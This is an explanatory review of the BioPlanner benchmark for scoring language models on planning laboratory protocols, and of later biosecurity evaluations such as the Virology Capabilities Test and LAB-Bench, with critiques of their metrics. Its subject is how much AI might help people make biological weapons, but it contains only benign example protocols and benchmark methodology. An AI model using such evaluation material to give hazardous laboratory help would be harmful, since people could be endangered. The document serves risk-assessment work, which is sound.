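# BioPlanner (2023) and what tests of laboratory planning say about biological risk from language models

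## How BioPlanner tests whether a model can plan an experiment

BioPlanner is an automatic test of how well a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can plan a biology experiment. O'Donoghue, Shtedritski and colleagues (2023) introduced the test along with BioProt, a dataset of 100 protocols (step-by-step written instructions for laboratory experiments), and used both to score OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They presented the paper in December 2023 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

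The authors worked at the University of Oxford, the Francis Crick Institute (a biomedical research centre in London), Align to Innovate and Future House. Align to Innovate aims to make biological datasets more reproducible and scalable, according to Ginkgo Bioworks' *Generating Open-Source AI-Ready Protein Expression Datasets with Align to Innovate*. Future House is a nonprofit in San Francisco led by the paper's last author, Samuel Rodriques, who had briefly run a laboratory at the Crick, according to Edison Scientific, a company he later co-founded. In *Announcing FutureHouse*, Rodriques (2023) wrote that its ten-year mission was to build AI systems that can do biological research with some independence. BioPlanner belongs to the same programme, as its authors wanted models to write protocols that software could turn into instructions for laboratory robots. They saw no way to measure progress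 without an expert reading every answer.

A model that can plan a harmless experiment may also help someone plan a dangerous one. The paper acknowledges this risk, and its authors say they excluded protocols from BioProt that a reader could easily use to make harmful compounds. They also hope their format will make hazardous output easier to detect. The International AI Safety Report 2026 lists writing laboratory instructions and troubleshooting experiments among the ways AI could lower barriers to biological weapons, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. How much this raises the real-world risk remains very uncertain, since making such weapons also involves practical obstacles.

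Analysts of biological risk from language models use the word "uplift" for how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for instance, gave novices (people with little or no laboratory experience) tasks to do on a computer, and compared those who had a language model with those who had only ordinary internet access. In a wet lab, where people or robots handle real cells, chemicals and equipment, success also depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, gives the examples of keeping stray microbes out of a sample and judging the health of cells by eye. BioPlanner scores written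 plans, so it measures neither uplift nor tacit knowledge.

### Why protocols are hard to grade

O'Donoghue and colleagues argue that comparing a model's protocol with a scientist's published one is a poor way to grade it, because small details can decide whether an experiment succeeds and the usual automatic measures of text similarity may miss them. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the runs of words that two texts share, while BERTScore compares numerical representations of their meaning. "Spin the tube, then remove the liquid" and "remove the liquid, then spin the tube" contain the same words, so a similarity score may rate them as close, though in many experiments following the second would discard the sample.

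Correct protocols also vary in detail. One scientist may describe preparing DNA for sequencing in one line, while another takes several paragraphs. Comparing the wording would make most of the longer version appear to be missing from the shorter one.

Expert graders can handle both problems, but slowly. Another language model can grade faster, although earlier work had found that such judges sometimes contradicted human experts, favoured longer and smoother answers, and changed their rankings when the answers were reordered. Grading was still a research problem three years later. *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reported that leading models often wrote incomplete or inconsistent protocols, and proposed a training reward based on a protocol's components.

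BioPlanner borrows its solution from robotics, where a planning program chooses from a fixed list of permitted actions. If a model has to build its protocol from such a list, a grader can check which action it chose at each step and ignore the prose. The paper compares this task to a series of multiple-choice questions.

### Building the answer key

The protocols come from Protocols.io, a website where scientists share methods, which then held more than 9,000 public entries. Each has a title, a description and a list of steps. An automatic filter removed entries that had no description, had fewer than three steps, contained tables, or relied on images or linked files that a text-only model could not read. The team then manually removed entries that were irrelevant to biology or too badly written for a person to reproduce. The 100 protocols in BioProt average 12.5 steps. Excluding tables and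 images limits the test to laboratory work that people can describe in plain text.

GPT-4 then acts as the "teacher", using the full protocol and one worked example of the conversion to write a set of pseudofunctions. A pseudofunction is a named laboratory action with blanks for its details, such as "spin the tube" with blanks for speed and time. It looks like a function in the programming language Python but contains no working code. GPT-4 next rewrites the protocol as pseudocode, an ordered list of pseudofunctions with their details filled in. On average, a protocol takes 10.3 pseudofunctions and 17.2 lines of pseudocode.

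A program checks each attempt and returns an error message to GPT-4 if the pseudocode is not valid Python, defines no pseudofunctions, or contains a pseudofunction without blanks or a number without a unit. Explanatory comments also trigger an error, so the name of a pseudofunction has to make the action clear. GPT-4 is then prompted one last time to check its own work for mistakes and omissions.

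A laboratory scientist then compared the pseudocode with the original, line by line, and corrected it. The scientist also judged whether the title and description were detailed enough for a competent colleague to attempt the experiment without the steps. Of the 100 protocols, 59 needed no edits, 24 needed changes to between one and three lines, and 17 needed more. The most common error was missing units, which a competent scientist could usually work around. More seriously, GPT-4 sometimes dropped details from long descriptions of how to handle a sample and left out the contents of buffers.

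O'Donoghue and colleagues conclude that the automatic steps alone produce a largely accurate dataset, and this holds for most of the protocols. But the edited protocols averaged 11.8 changed lines, and since 24 of them had at most three, the other 17 must have averaged about 25. Roughly one answer key in six therefore needed heavy rewriting before it could be used for grading.

The model under test, the "student", receives the title, the description, the permitted pseudofunctions and one worked example of the format, but not the steps. GPT-4 can both translate the protocols and act as the student because translating a written protocol is much easier than reconstructing it from a short description. Where the original descriptions were too brief for this, the team also tried two-sentence summaries that GPT-4 had written from the steps.

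The teacher tends to define pseudofunctions in the order the protocol uses them, so the unshuffled list gives the student much of the sequence. The team therefore ran the tests with the list both in its original order and shuffled. Some runs also included an error-checking loop, which flagged faulty syntax and any action outside the permitted list.

### Tasks and scores

In next-step prediction, the student also receives the pseudocode up to a certain line and must supply the next line. Accuracy is the share of lines for which the student picks the same pseudofunction as the answer key.

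Full protocol generation is harder, because the student has to write every line itself. Each use of a pseudofunction counts as a call, and repeated uses count separately. Precision is the share of the student's calls that match calls in the reference (the answer key's version), and recall is the share of the reference's calls that the student's version contains. Neither depends on order. For that the paper uses the normalised Levenshtein distance, which is the number of steps that must be added, deleted or replaced to turn the model's sequence into the reference sequence, divided by the length of the reference:

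distance = (additions + deletions + replacements) ÷ steps in the reference

A distance of zero means a perfect match, and lower is better. The distance can exceed 1 because a model can write many surplus steps. GPT-4 averaged between about 0.4 and 0.7, depending on the set-up.

Function retrieval tests whether the student can pick out the pseudofunctions that a protocol needs. The student gets a list that mixes them with others from unrelated protocols or, in a harder version, from the protocols with the most similar descriptions. Its selection is scored on precision and recall. This task comes closest to assembling a new experiment from a library of known steps.

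The first two tasks also score the details in the blanks, but only where the student chose the right pseudofunction, so that one mistake does not count twice. BioPlanner scores the names of the blanks by precision and recall, and their values by BLEU and SciBERTscore. SciBERTscore converts each value into a list of numbers with SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, and averages how closely the student's lists line up with the reference's (their cosine similarity). The paper therefore grades temperatures, volumes and times by text similarity, which it avoids when grading the steps.

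### A worked example

The paper prints one protocol in full, the ethanol precipitation of DNA, a routine way to concentrate or clean a DNA sample. Salt and ethanol make the DNA come out of solution, and a centrifuge spins it into a pellet at the bottom of the tube. The scientist then pours off the liquid, dries the pellet and dissolves it again. The calls in the reference and in the model's prediction compare as follows.

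| Reference | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Add salt | Add salt |
| Add ethanol | Add ethanol |
| Mix | Mix |
| Freeze | Freeze |
| Spin | Spin |
| Remove liquid | Remove liquid |
| – | Add ethanol |
| – | Mix |
| – | Spin |
| – | Remove liquid |
| Dry pellet | Dry pellet |
| Dissolve pellet | Dissolve pellet |

The prediction contains all 8 reference calls, so recall is 100%. Of its 12 calls, 8 are in the reference, so precision is 67%. Deleting the 4 extra calls would produce the reference, which makes the distance 4/8, or 0.5. By these scores, the plan looks mediocre.

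However, the four extra calls describe a wash, which laboratories commonly include. QIAGEN's *Handling DNA*, a bench guide from a laboratory kit supplier, covers a close variant of the method that uses a different alcohol. It tells readers to rinse the pellet with 70% ethanol, spin it again and pour off the liquid to remove salt that came out of solution with the DNA. Davidson College's student protocol, *How to "Clean" DNA* (2012), also includes a 70% ethanol wash.

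The reference lacks the step because the Protocols.io entry, *Ethanol precipitation of nucleic acids (Eppendorf tubes)* (2015), copies a page from OpenWetWare, a wiki for laboratory methods, but leaves out a user's note about the wash. The original page, *Ethanol precipitation of nucleic acids*, lists 70% ethanol among the materials, and the note near the end describes the wash: add the ethanol, spin for five minutes at 4 °C, remove the liquid, then dry. *Ethanol Precipitation* (2010), from the student synthetic biology competition iGEM, adapts the same wiki page and makes the wash a regular step. The model's version has the same five-minute spin at 4 °C, so the model may have reproduced the wash from a page in its training data. The score cannot be used to tell whether it did that or planned the step.

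So the distance of 0.5 measures disagreement with one written version of the method, and here the disagreement was probably an improvement. A plan that fails can also score well. If a model copied the reference exactly but left out the spin, its precision would be 100%, its recall 87.5% and its distance only 1/8, or 0.125, far better than the result above. But without the spin there would be no pellet, and most of the DNA would be lost with the liquid.

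The prediction contains a likely mistake that the step scores cannot detect. The reference adds one-tenth of the sample's volume of sodium acetate, a salt, at a concentration of 3 M (moles per litre). The prediction adds the same proportion at 0.3 M. QIAGEN gives 0.3 M as the concentration of the finished mixture, so the model seems to have given the final concentration instead of that of the solution being added. An experienced scientist would probably notice, but a novice who followed the line literally would add only a tenth of the intended salt and might lose DNA. The next line of the prediction uses 2.5 volumes of ethanol where the reference uses 2, which is harmless because the original protocol allows 2 to 3. BLEU and SciBERTscore compare the wording of such values, not the chemistry, so they cannot distinguish a tenfold error from a permitted choice.

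### What the test leaves out

The student never has to come up with the actions unaided. For ethanol precipitation, the list already names adding salt, adding ethanol, freezing, spinning and drying, which is a good part of the recipe. Even in function retrieval, every correct action is on the list. BioPlanner does not score the harder task of planning an experiment without such a list. The list can also limit what a model is able to write. The pseudofunction for adding ethanol has a parameter for volume but none for concentration, so the student had no proper place to enter the 70% that the wash calls for.

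The scores also don't cover access to equipment and materials. A plan that calls for a refrigerated centrifuge can match the reference perfectly even if the laboratory doesn't have one, and the student model does not have to find a supplier or a substitute. The authors themselves carried out only one of the two new protocols that GPT-4 wrote for them, which was for growing and freezing *E. coli* bacteria, because they did not have the algae that the other required.

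The pseudocode also leaves out manual skill. It reduces removing the liquid to a single call with one blank, for the name of the solution, but at the bench it is easy to lose the sample at this step. OpenWetWare warns that the pellet is clear, can be very small and usually looks like a little smudge, and advises marking the outer edge of the tube before the spin to show where the pellet will be. QIAGEN recommends tipping the tube so that the pellet stays on the upper side. Both caution that DNA is hard to dissolve again if it gets too dry. None of this advice appears in the pseudocode, and even the written advice is incomplete, because spotting the pellet and pouring without disturbing it take practice.

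## What GPT-4 could and could not do in 2023

GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on most of BioPlanner's tests, but both models did much worse when the task included less of the answer. O'Donoghue and colleagues averaged the next-step and full-protocol results over five runs. The full-protocol rows below come from runs without the error-checking loop, which made little consistent difference.

| Test | Action list | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
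|---|---|---|---|
| Next step, accuracy | Original order | 65% | 70.6% |
| Next step, accuracy | Shuffled | 36.1% | 57.0% |
| Full protocol, precision | Original order | 93.4% | 91.9% |
| Full protocol, precision | Shuffled | 91.8% | 92.6% |
| Full protocol, recall | Original order | 89.9% | 90.8% |
| Full protocol, recall | Shuffled | 85.9% | 87.7% |
| Full protocol, distance (lower is better) | Original order | 0.498 | 0.396 |
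| Full protocol, distance (lower is better) | Shuffled | 0.945 | 0.722 |
| Retrieval, precision | Mixed with random actions | 36.7% | 48.8% |
| Retrieval, precision | Mixed with similar actions | 24.2% | 32.5% |

Precision above 90% on full protocols is weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks. Every action on the list belongs in the protocol, so a model loses precision only by repeating an action too often or inventing one. The average protocol has about 10 listed actions and 17 lines, so a program with no knowledge of biology could call each action once, in any order, and score 100% on precision and roughly 60% on recall. The models' recall of 86 to 91% is better evidence, because they had to work out which actions recur.

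The two models differed mainly in how they ordered the actions. With the list of actions in its original order, a 17-line protocol from GPT-4 would need about 7 corrections to match the reference, and one from GPT-3.5 about 9. That gap is more than twice the typical variation between runs. With the list shuffled, the protocols would need about 12 and 16 corrections, but five runs are too few to establish the size of GPT-4's lead because its results varied so much in this condition (a standard deviation of 0.311 corrections per line, against a gap of 0.223).

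### What the order of the list gave away

The original list roughly follows the order of the protocol, so a student model could often find the next step by taking the next unused item. Shuffling the list changes only its order, so the drop in scores must come from losing this clue. GPT-3.5 seems to have relied on it heavily, since its score fell 29 percentage points after shuffling, compared with less than 14 for GPT-4.

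The shuffled scores are therefore the better measure of planning, and they show a wider gap between the models, 21 points on next-step prediction instead of 6. They also show that GPT-4 knew a fair amount about laboratory work. It was right 57% of the time, while random guessing among about ten actions would be right around 10% of the time.

The retrieval task gave GPT-4 less help, because it had to choose the actions it needed from a list that also included actions from other protocols. When the other protocols were unrelated, about half of its selections were correct and it found about half of the actions it needed. With similar protocols, only a third of its selections were correct and it found 39% of the needed actions. O'Donoghue and colleagues suggest that ambiguous names may partly explain the lower scores. A model that picks "Mix" when the answer key has "MixSubstance" gets no credit,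 and such near-duplicates are more common among similar protocols.

Yi, Lim and Yoon (2024) made the same criticism more strongly in *ProtoMed-LLM*, an evaluation method built on BioPlanner. They found that different names for identical actions lowered scores and made the test inconsistent, so they replaced the separate lists with one fixed set of common laboratory actions. This also removes the clue from list order. But their models received the full written steps and only had to translate them, so their results provide little evidence about planning.

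### Temperatures, volumes and times

The details in GPT-4's full protocols scored only about 0.11 to 0.12 on BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1. BLEU measures shared wording, so the score is not the fraction of details that were correct. In the ethanol precipitation example, the reference gives the freezer temperature as "-20" and the prediction gives "-20°C". The reference says to freeze the sample "overnight", while the prediction allows "30 minutes to overnight". Both differences can lower the score, although the first is only a missing unit.

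GPT-4's BLEU score was about 0.35 when it had to supply only the next line. It probably scored higher on that task because it could see the earlier lines and copy how they named solutions and wrote values, not because it knew three times as much about quantities. Later results also suggest that BLEU is a poor guide to ability. *BioProBench* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2025), a much larger test of biology protocols, found that the model best at putting steps in order had one of the lowest BLEU scores among the general-purpose models when it wrote protocols.

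SciBERTscore gives the opposite impression. GPT-4's details scored about 83 out of 100 in full protocols and 88 in next-step prediction, but scores of this type can stay high even when a number changes completely. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested BERTScore, the measure that inspired SciBERTscore, on financial sentences that differed only in their numbers. "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" and the same sentence with 20% scored 0.97 for similarity. BERTScore also rated 4% as closer to 40% than to 3.56%.

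The measure could partly detect the size of a numerical change. When Huang and colleagues changed a number at random, it ranked the closest variant above the farthest about 92% of the time. When they compared changes across different sentences, using finer changes such as an extra decimal place, its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. A version trained on financial text did no better, which is some reason to doubt that SciBERT's scientific training solves the problem. This evidence is indirect, though, because SciBERTscore compares short values, while Huang and colleagues tested whole sentences that shared nearly all their words.

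Readers therefore can't calculate from either score what share of GPT-4's quantities would have worked in the lab, and the paper doesn't report that share. A useful grader would have to convert units and check each value against an acceptable range. Even the newer scoring method from Sun and colleagues, which checks actions, materials and conditions separately, compares conditions by the word fragments they share.

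### The comparison with one student

O'Donoghue and colleagues gave some of the tasks to one biomedical sciences undergraduate, who had internet access and unlimited time, to see how the tasks related to human ability. On 32 next-step items with shuffled lists, the student scored 54.8%, close to GPT-4's 57.0%. No whole number of correct answers out of 32 gives 54.8%, although 17 out of 31 does.

With so few items, the margin of error is around 17 points either way, so the student could have been clearly better or clearly worse than GPT-4. It is also unclear what a good score would be. The student had time and a search engine but still disagreed with the answer key on nearly half of the items, perhaps through inexperience, or perhaps because many protocols have more than one reasonable next step. An experienced scientist's score would help to distinguish between these explanations, but the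 team did not collect one.

The student did far better than GPT-4 at picking the right actions from a mixed list. On 20 items with random distractors, the student's precision was 87.5%, against 48.8% for GPT-4. BioPlanner gives the student's recall as "0.84%", apparently meaning 84%, against 49.4% for GPT-4. The student faced the same kind of list, which weakens the argument that ambiguous names caused GPT-4's poor results, at least with random distractors. BioPlanner suggests that the many similar actions in the list may have distracted GPT-4, but that describes the harder version of the task, and these gaps are from the easier one.

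The paper has no human score for writing a full protocol. It also doesn't say how the team recruited the student. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a later standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state this, along with the number of participants and their qualifications. One student is enough to show that a person can do the selection task well, but not to compare GPT-4 with undergraduates in general.

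### Growing and freezing *E. coli*

BioPlanner also tested whether GPT-4 could use BioProt to write a new protocol that worked. The team built an agent, a version of GPT-4 that could search the dataset by itself, and asked it for protocols for growing a single colony of *E. coli* overnight and then mixing the bacteria with glycerol so that they could be frozen and stored. Laboratories do this routinely, usually with harmless strains.

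The agent searched once for each job and chose two protocols, "Overnight Bacterial Batch Culture" from the first search and "Glycerol Stock" from the second. The researchers then prompted GPT-4 to write a single plan using only the eight pseudofunctions from these protocols. The hardest part was already done, because the two protocols together covered the whole task and their titles nearly matched the request.

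A scientist reviewed the plan and judged it accurate and detailed enough for a competent colleague to follow. The team then carried it out using the values GPT-4 had supplied. An hour after finishing, they thawed the cells and spread them on a plate of nutrient agar. Ten hours later, bacteria were growing on the plate, while a control plate without *E. coli* stayed clear. O'Donoghue and colleagues conclude that the protocol was correct.

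The result shows that GPT-4 could join two known procedures into a plan that a trained person could use. The team ran the experiment only once, and an hour in the freezer is a weak test of a method meant for long-term storage. The control plate makes it less likely that contamination caused the growth, but the team did not run a human-written protocol for comparison.

The scientist also had to fill gaps. For instance, the plan adds an antibiotic to the growth medium that would stop most *E. coli* from growing, but it does not specify a resistant strain. A trained microbiologist would know to use one, but a novice might not. Several units and the glycerol concentration appear only in explanatory comments, which BioPlanner's checks on reference pseudocode would have rejected. The team did not score the plan with BioPlanner, so the experiment cannot show whether a good score predicts success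 in the laboratory.

The second plan was to grow *Symbiodinium*, a group of algae that live inside corals, then extract their DNA and run it on a gel. A scientist approved this plan as well, but the team never tried it.

### How far to trust the scores

BioPlanner tested GPT-4 against answer keys that GPT-4 had drafted. This may have given it an advantage over other models, because it would tend to divide an experiment into the same steps as the keys. Shuffling the list of functions given to the models does not remove any such advantage. Testing the models against answer keys written by people or by an unrelated model would show how large the effect was.

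As with the ethanol wash, a good score may partly reflect GPT-4's memory of public protocols in its training data. BioPlanner reports no check for this, such as comparing scores on protocols published before and after GPT-4's training cutoff. Both problems would tend to raise GPT-4's scores, while an answer key that accepts only one version of a method would lower them. The net effect is unknown.

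The distance score is also flawed, because a model can improve it by writing less. A missing step requires one correction, while a misplaced step usually requires two. When the list was shuffled, a small version of Meta's Llama 2 found only 45% of the required calls, compared with 88% for GPT-4, yet its distance score was better, at 0.63 against GPT-4's 0.722. A blank answer would score 1, only slightly worse than GPT-3.5's 0.945.

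Some of the published figures are difficult to reconcile. BioPlanner reports a recall of 30.4% and a distance of 0.56 for Llama 2 with a shuffled list and the error-checking loop. If both figures cover the same answers, they cannot both be right, because each missing call needs at least one correction, which would make the distance at least about 0.70. In a separate comparison of protocol descriptions, GPT-4 scored 46.1% on next-step prediction with the original descriptions and a shuffled list, 11 points below the main result for what appears to be nearly the same set-up. Replacing the original descriptions with GPT-4's own summaries raised the score only to 48.4%.

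O'Donoghue and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to judge whether a generated plan or the reference better matched the description. It chose GPT-4's plans 41 to 44% of the time and GPT-3.5's plans 36 to 41% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the plans were mostly correct or GPT-4 could not recognise mistakes. One result suggests the second explanation: shuffling nearly doubled GPT-3.5's distance from the reference, yet GPT-4 chose GPT-3.5's plans slightly more often afterwards (40.9%, up from 35.6%). However, the distance score may have exaggerated the decline in quality.

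### The authors' verdict and the risk of misuse

BioPlanner says of the two models that "there is more to be desired in terms of performance". It presents the *E. coli* experiment as an application of the dataset and describes its measure as useful for comparing models and approaches.

BioPlanner's statement on misuse is one short paragraph. It mentions that the team left easily misused protocols out of BioProt, and it calls for more research on aligning language models and restricting dangerous outputs. The paper does not explain how the team screened protocols for danger, and none of the filtering rules it lists covers this.

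The team hopes that pseudofunctions will make hazardous output easier to detect, but did not test this. Harmless and dangerous work both involve actions such as mixing, spinning and incubating, so a detector would probably have to examine the materials and quantities in the blanks, the part of a plan that BioPlanner measures least well. The team also did not test GPT-4 on hazardous protocols, and the statement includes no estimate of how much the model could help someone who wanted to cause harm.

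## How risk assessments used BioPlanner and the tests that followed

Biosecurity analysts cited BioPlanner within two months of its presentation, but for an ability it had not tested, writing scripts for laboratory robots. On 2 February 2024 SecureBio, a nonprofit biosecurity research organisation, sent comments to NIST, the US standards agency, which had asked for advice on carrying out a presidential order on AI. In the comments, Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024) wrote that the need for tacit knowledge had long hindered the making of biological weapons, and that people who lacked it might hand some of the work to laboratory robots. They wrote that language models could help turn plain language into scripts for liquid-handling robots, citing BioPlanner and a 2023 paper by Inagaki and colleagues, but called these abilities "relatively limited".

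The title of the other paper, *LLMs Can Generate Robotic Scripts from Goal-Oriented Instructions in Biological Laboratory Automation*, matches the claim closely. BioPlanner supports only an earlier step, planning the actions. A robot could not run BioPlanner's pseudofunctions without further software, and a person carried out the *E. coli* experiment. BioPlanner's introduction may have encouraged the broader reading, since O'Donoghue and colleagues write there of "automatically designing and successfully executing a lab experiment using GPT-4".

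SecureBio's comments depend little on the citation. In them, Esvelt and colleagues relied on studies with people by RAND and OpenAI to say that current models did not seem to raise biological risk significantly. They were concerned about the future, and compared the possible change to the way language models already helped people who could not program to build apps and websites. They asked NIST to encourage several kinds of test, from multiple-choice questions to practical tasks, and to track how scores changed over time.

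SecureBio later built its own tests of this kind, including one for the ability it had cited BioPlanner for. In that test, the model must write Python code that makes a liquid-handling robot join pieces of DNA, with a simulator of the robot to help. In April 2026, SecureBio reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did well on this task and, like other leading models, beat the median human expert on the set of tests that includes it. "Relatively limited" therefore no longer describes how well models write robot code, even if it was accurate in 2024.

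### The international report of 2024

In May 2024 a group of researchers chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which governments had commissioned at the Bletchley Park AI summit. Its section on dual-use science, meaning research that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends, credits advanced models with "some ability to design and troubleshoot laboratory experiments". The source cited is a 2023 report by Carter and colleagues for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, although the wording could also describe BioPlanner. The references for the claim that models can direct laboratory robots include Inagaki and colleagues.

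Bengio's group found no studies of whether AI systems made malicious actors more capable in practical laboratory work. The few studies of access to information had produced mixed results. Experts disagreed about how much more models could help with troubleshooting than an internet search could. They agreed that models able to interpret images and video would be more useful in the laboratory, but nobody had tested this. The successor report, the International AI Safety Report 2026, still lists troubleshooting among the ways AI could lower barriers.

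*K-Bench* (2026), which measures how well AI agents handle real requests from scientists, groups BioPlanner with later tests of laboratory procedure. But AI developers mostly used the later tests to assess risk.

### From ordering steps to finding faults

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the published biological risk tests of eight developers. The three most common public tests were the Virology Capabilities Test, parts of a suite called LAB-Bench, and WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a model that writes and analyses computer code, used all three and BioLP-bench, but not BioPlanner.

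Most of the laboratory tests among these ask a model to find what is wrong with an experiment. BioLP-bench (Ivanov, 2024) gives the model a complete protocol containing a mistake that would make the experiment fail, along with some harmless changes. The model has to identify the mistake in its own words, and another model grades the answer. In the ethanol precipitation example, the mistake could be leaving out the spin, and a harmless change could be using 2.5 volumes of ethanol instead of 2.

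BioLP-bench separates harmful changes to a protocol from harmless ones, which BioPlanner's distance score cannot do. But it does not test planning, because the model is given the whole protocol and only has to check it.

ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench, uses published protocols in which a step has been changed or removed. The model reads the faulty protocol and a hypothetical result, then picks the correction from a list of answers. It therefore has to work out what caused the experiment to fail, but the list helps it in much the same way as BioPlanner's list of permitted actions. Samuel Rodriques is an author of both tests.

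SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, created the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well models can help with practical problems in virus research. Its 322 questions, some with images, cover topics such as growing cells and working out why an experiment failed. According to SecureBio, the test includes methods that could be misused but leaves out overtly hazardous material. A model must select every correct answer to get credit for a question. The questions are meant to be impossible to answer by searching the internet, whereas a BioPlanner answer key is a version of a page that anyone can download. Some questions draw on tacit knowledge, but only the part that an expert can put into words or show in a picture.

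Risk assessments still test whether models can put the steps of a protocol in order. For one of Meta's private tests, experts wrote 60 protocols for growing and producing 15 low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones. The test's 400 multiple-choice questions ask a model to predict the next step, correct the order or find a missing step. Of the tests in Meta's report, this one is the most similar to BioPlanner. A model is less likely to have memorised the answers because the protocols were written for the test and Meta keeps it private.

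### How models compare with experts

Meta ran these tests on its Code World Model and three other models whose weights anyone can download. The table gives the results for Meta's model and for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which scored higher on every test. SecureBio also made the molecular biology test, which is modelled on the virology one but covers routine laboratory methods. Meta gives no human score for the first and last rows.

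| Test | Experts | Code World Model | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLP-bench | – | 17.7% | 25.0% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text-only questions | 22.0% | 23.8% | 40.7% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33.0% | 32.7% | 47.4% |
| Meta's private protocol test | – | 43.6% | 50.3% |

All four models scored below human experts on ProtocolQA. So gpt-oss-120b did almost twice as well as experts on one troubleshooting test but worse than them on another. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because a virologist who misses one of several correct answers gets no credit for the question. Either way, the meaning of "expert-level troubleshooting" depends on the test.

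The virology baseline is itself hard to interpret. When the test came out in 2025, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions within their own specialties, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, so they disagreed with the answer key on nearly four questions in five. Strict scoring and hard questions could explain much of this, but so could questions on which competent virologists differ. The undergraduate's score on BioPlanner is ambiguous in the same way.

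Still, models have scored well above that baseline. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% when the test came out, and it beat 94% of the experts on the questions each of them had answered. GPT-5.5 reached 52.0% in April 2026, higher than every expert who took the test, and SecureBio noted that only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done this before. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group in June 2026, scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 60% on the molecular biology test, again above all the experts.

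SecureBio's scientists also directly questioned a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI had not trained to refuse requests. They found that it gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks but still needed a person to make up for its limited judgement. Unlike the scores, this finding provides information about a person and a model working together. However, it rests on a small set of expert impressions and concerns people who already know the field.

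### Newer protocol tests

Later researchers made protocol tests larger and harder to pass by ruling out wrong answers. BioProBench (2025) tests models on correcting errors as well as writing protocols. LABBench2 (2026), which Rodriques also co-wrote, revises LAB-Bench and includes a new ProtocolQA in which the model writes its answer instead of choosing one.

*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) takes its questions from real laboratory work. The researchers work at Benchling, which makes software that scientists use to record experiments. They compared published protocols with the versions that scientists had adapted for their own experiments, then turned the differences into 149 questions. The tested model receives the published protocol and a request worded as a scientist might word it, and can search the internet. Another model grades the answer against a weighted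 list of points, including the later steps that a change would affect. For example, if a scientist doubles the volume of a sample, a good answer would also have to adjust whatever the scientist adds to it afterwards.

This is closer to everyday laboratory planning than ordering a supplied list of actions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best, earning 59.2% of the available points, while the other eight models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. Sivakumar and colleagues found that models did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence, but worse on questions that required tacit knowledge or a sense of which approach an expert would favour.

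Taking the best of ten answers to each question raised Claude Opus 5's score to about 75%. But the researchers picked the best answer using the grades, which a person in the lab would not have. An expert might still recognise the best plan, but a novice might well choose a worse one.

BenchBench-Protocol shares some of BioPlanner's weaknesses. Its answer keys start from what one scientist did, though at least two experienced scientists reviewed each question. The grader was GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the nine models under test. The team chose difficult questions and did not collect expert scores, so it is unclear how a competent scientist would compare with Claude Opus 5. The test also does not measure whether the model's advice improves an experiment.

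### What a high score means for risk

Researchers disagree about how much weight a troubleshooting score should carry. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses protocol troubleshooting as one of its three measures of biological and chemical risk, on the grounds that a model good at finding experimental errors could remove technical obstacles to making weapons. The scores help place models in risk zones. Green-zone models are suitable for routine release, yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards and controlled release, and red-zone models should not be developed or released further until the risk is under control.

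Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models and could not rule out that most of them belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risk. It said that firmer claims would require detailed study of how an attack might happen. The result is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the models had given anyone dangerous help.

Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative about real risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP, because it targets practical knowledge that is relevant to producing viruses and hard to find elsewhere. The planted errors in ProtocolQA may not resemble the mistakes people make in a laboratory. Someone with bad intentions could also look up the correct protocol, so it is unclear what spotting the error would add.

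The same objection applies to BioLP-bench, which also plants errors in protocols, and more strongly to BioPlanner. A student model in BioPlanner is scored on reconstructing a protocol that is already on Protocols.io. Even a perfect reconstruction offers little uplift to a person who can find the original. The skill would matter more if a model could plan an experiment that nobody had written up, but BioPlanner's scores do not measure that.

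Ho and Berg also point out that a model that fails these tests probably adds little risk, but the implications of a pass are unclear. For BioPlanner, even a bad result is hard to interpret, because sound answers that differ from its answer keys lose marks. GPT-4's weak scores in 2023 were therefore only slightly reassuring.

Sceptics of the risk point to two obstacles, the manual side of tacit knowledge and access to a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg accept that written tests miss both, but think sceptics may overstate them. They write that expert virologists do not single out manual skill as much more important than other obstacles, and that many people already have access to laboratories. They conclude that the tests provide no strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Even so, they think Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude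 Opus 4 as a precaution, because the company's tests could not rule out the danger.

Both they and Shanghai AI Lab treat a risk that nobody can exclude as a reason to act. Deciding where to set a threshold is harder. If the threshold were the performance of human experts, gpt-oss-120b would cross it on the Virology Capabilities Test but stay below it on ProtocolQA.

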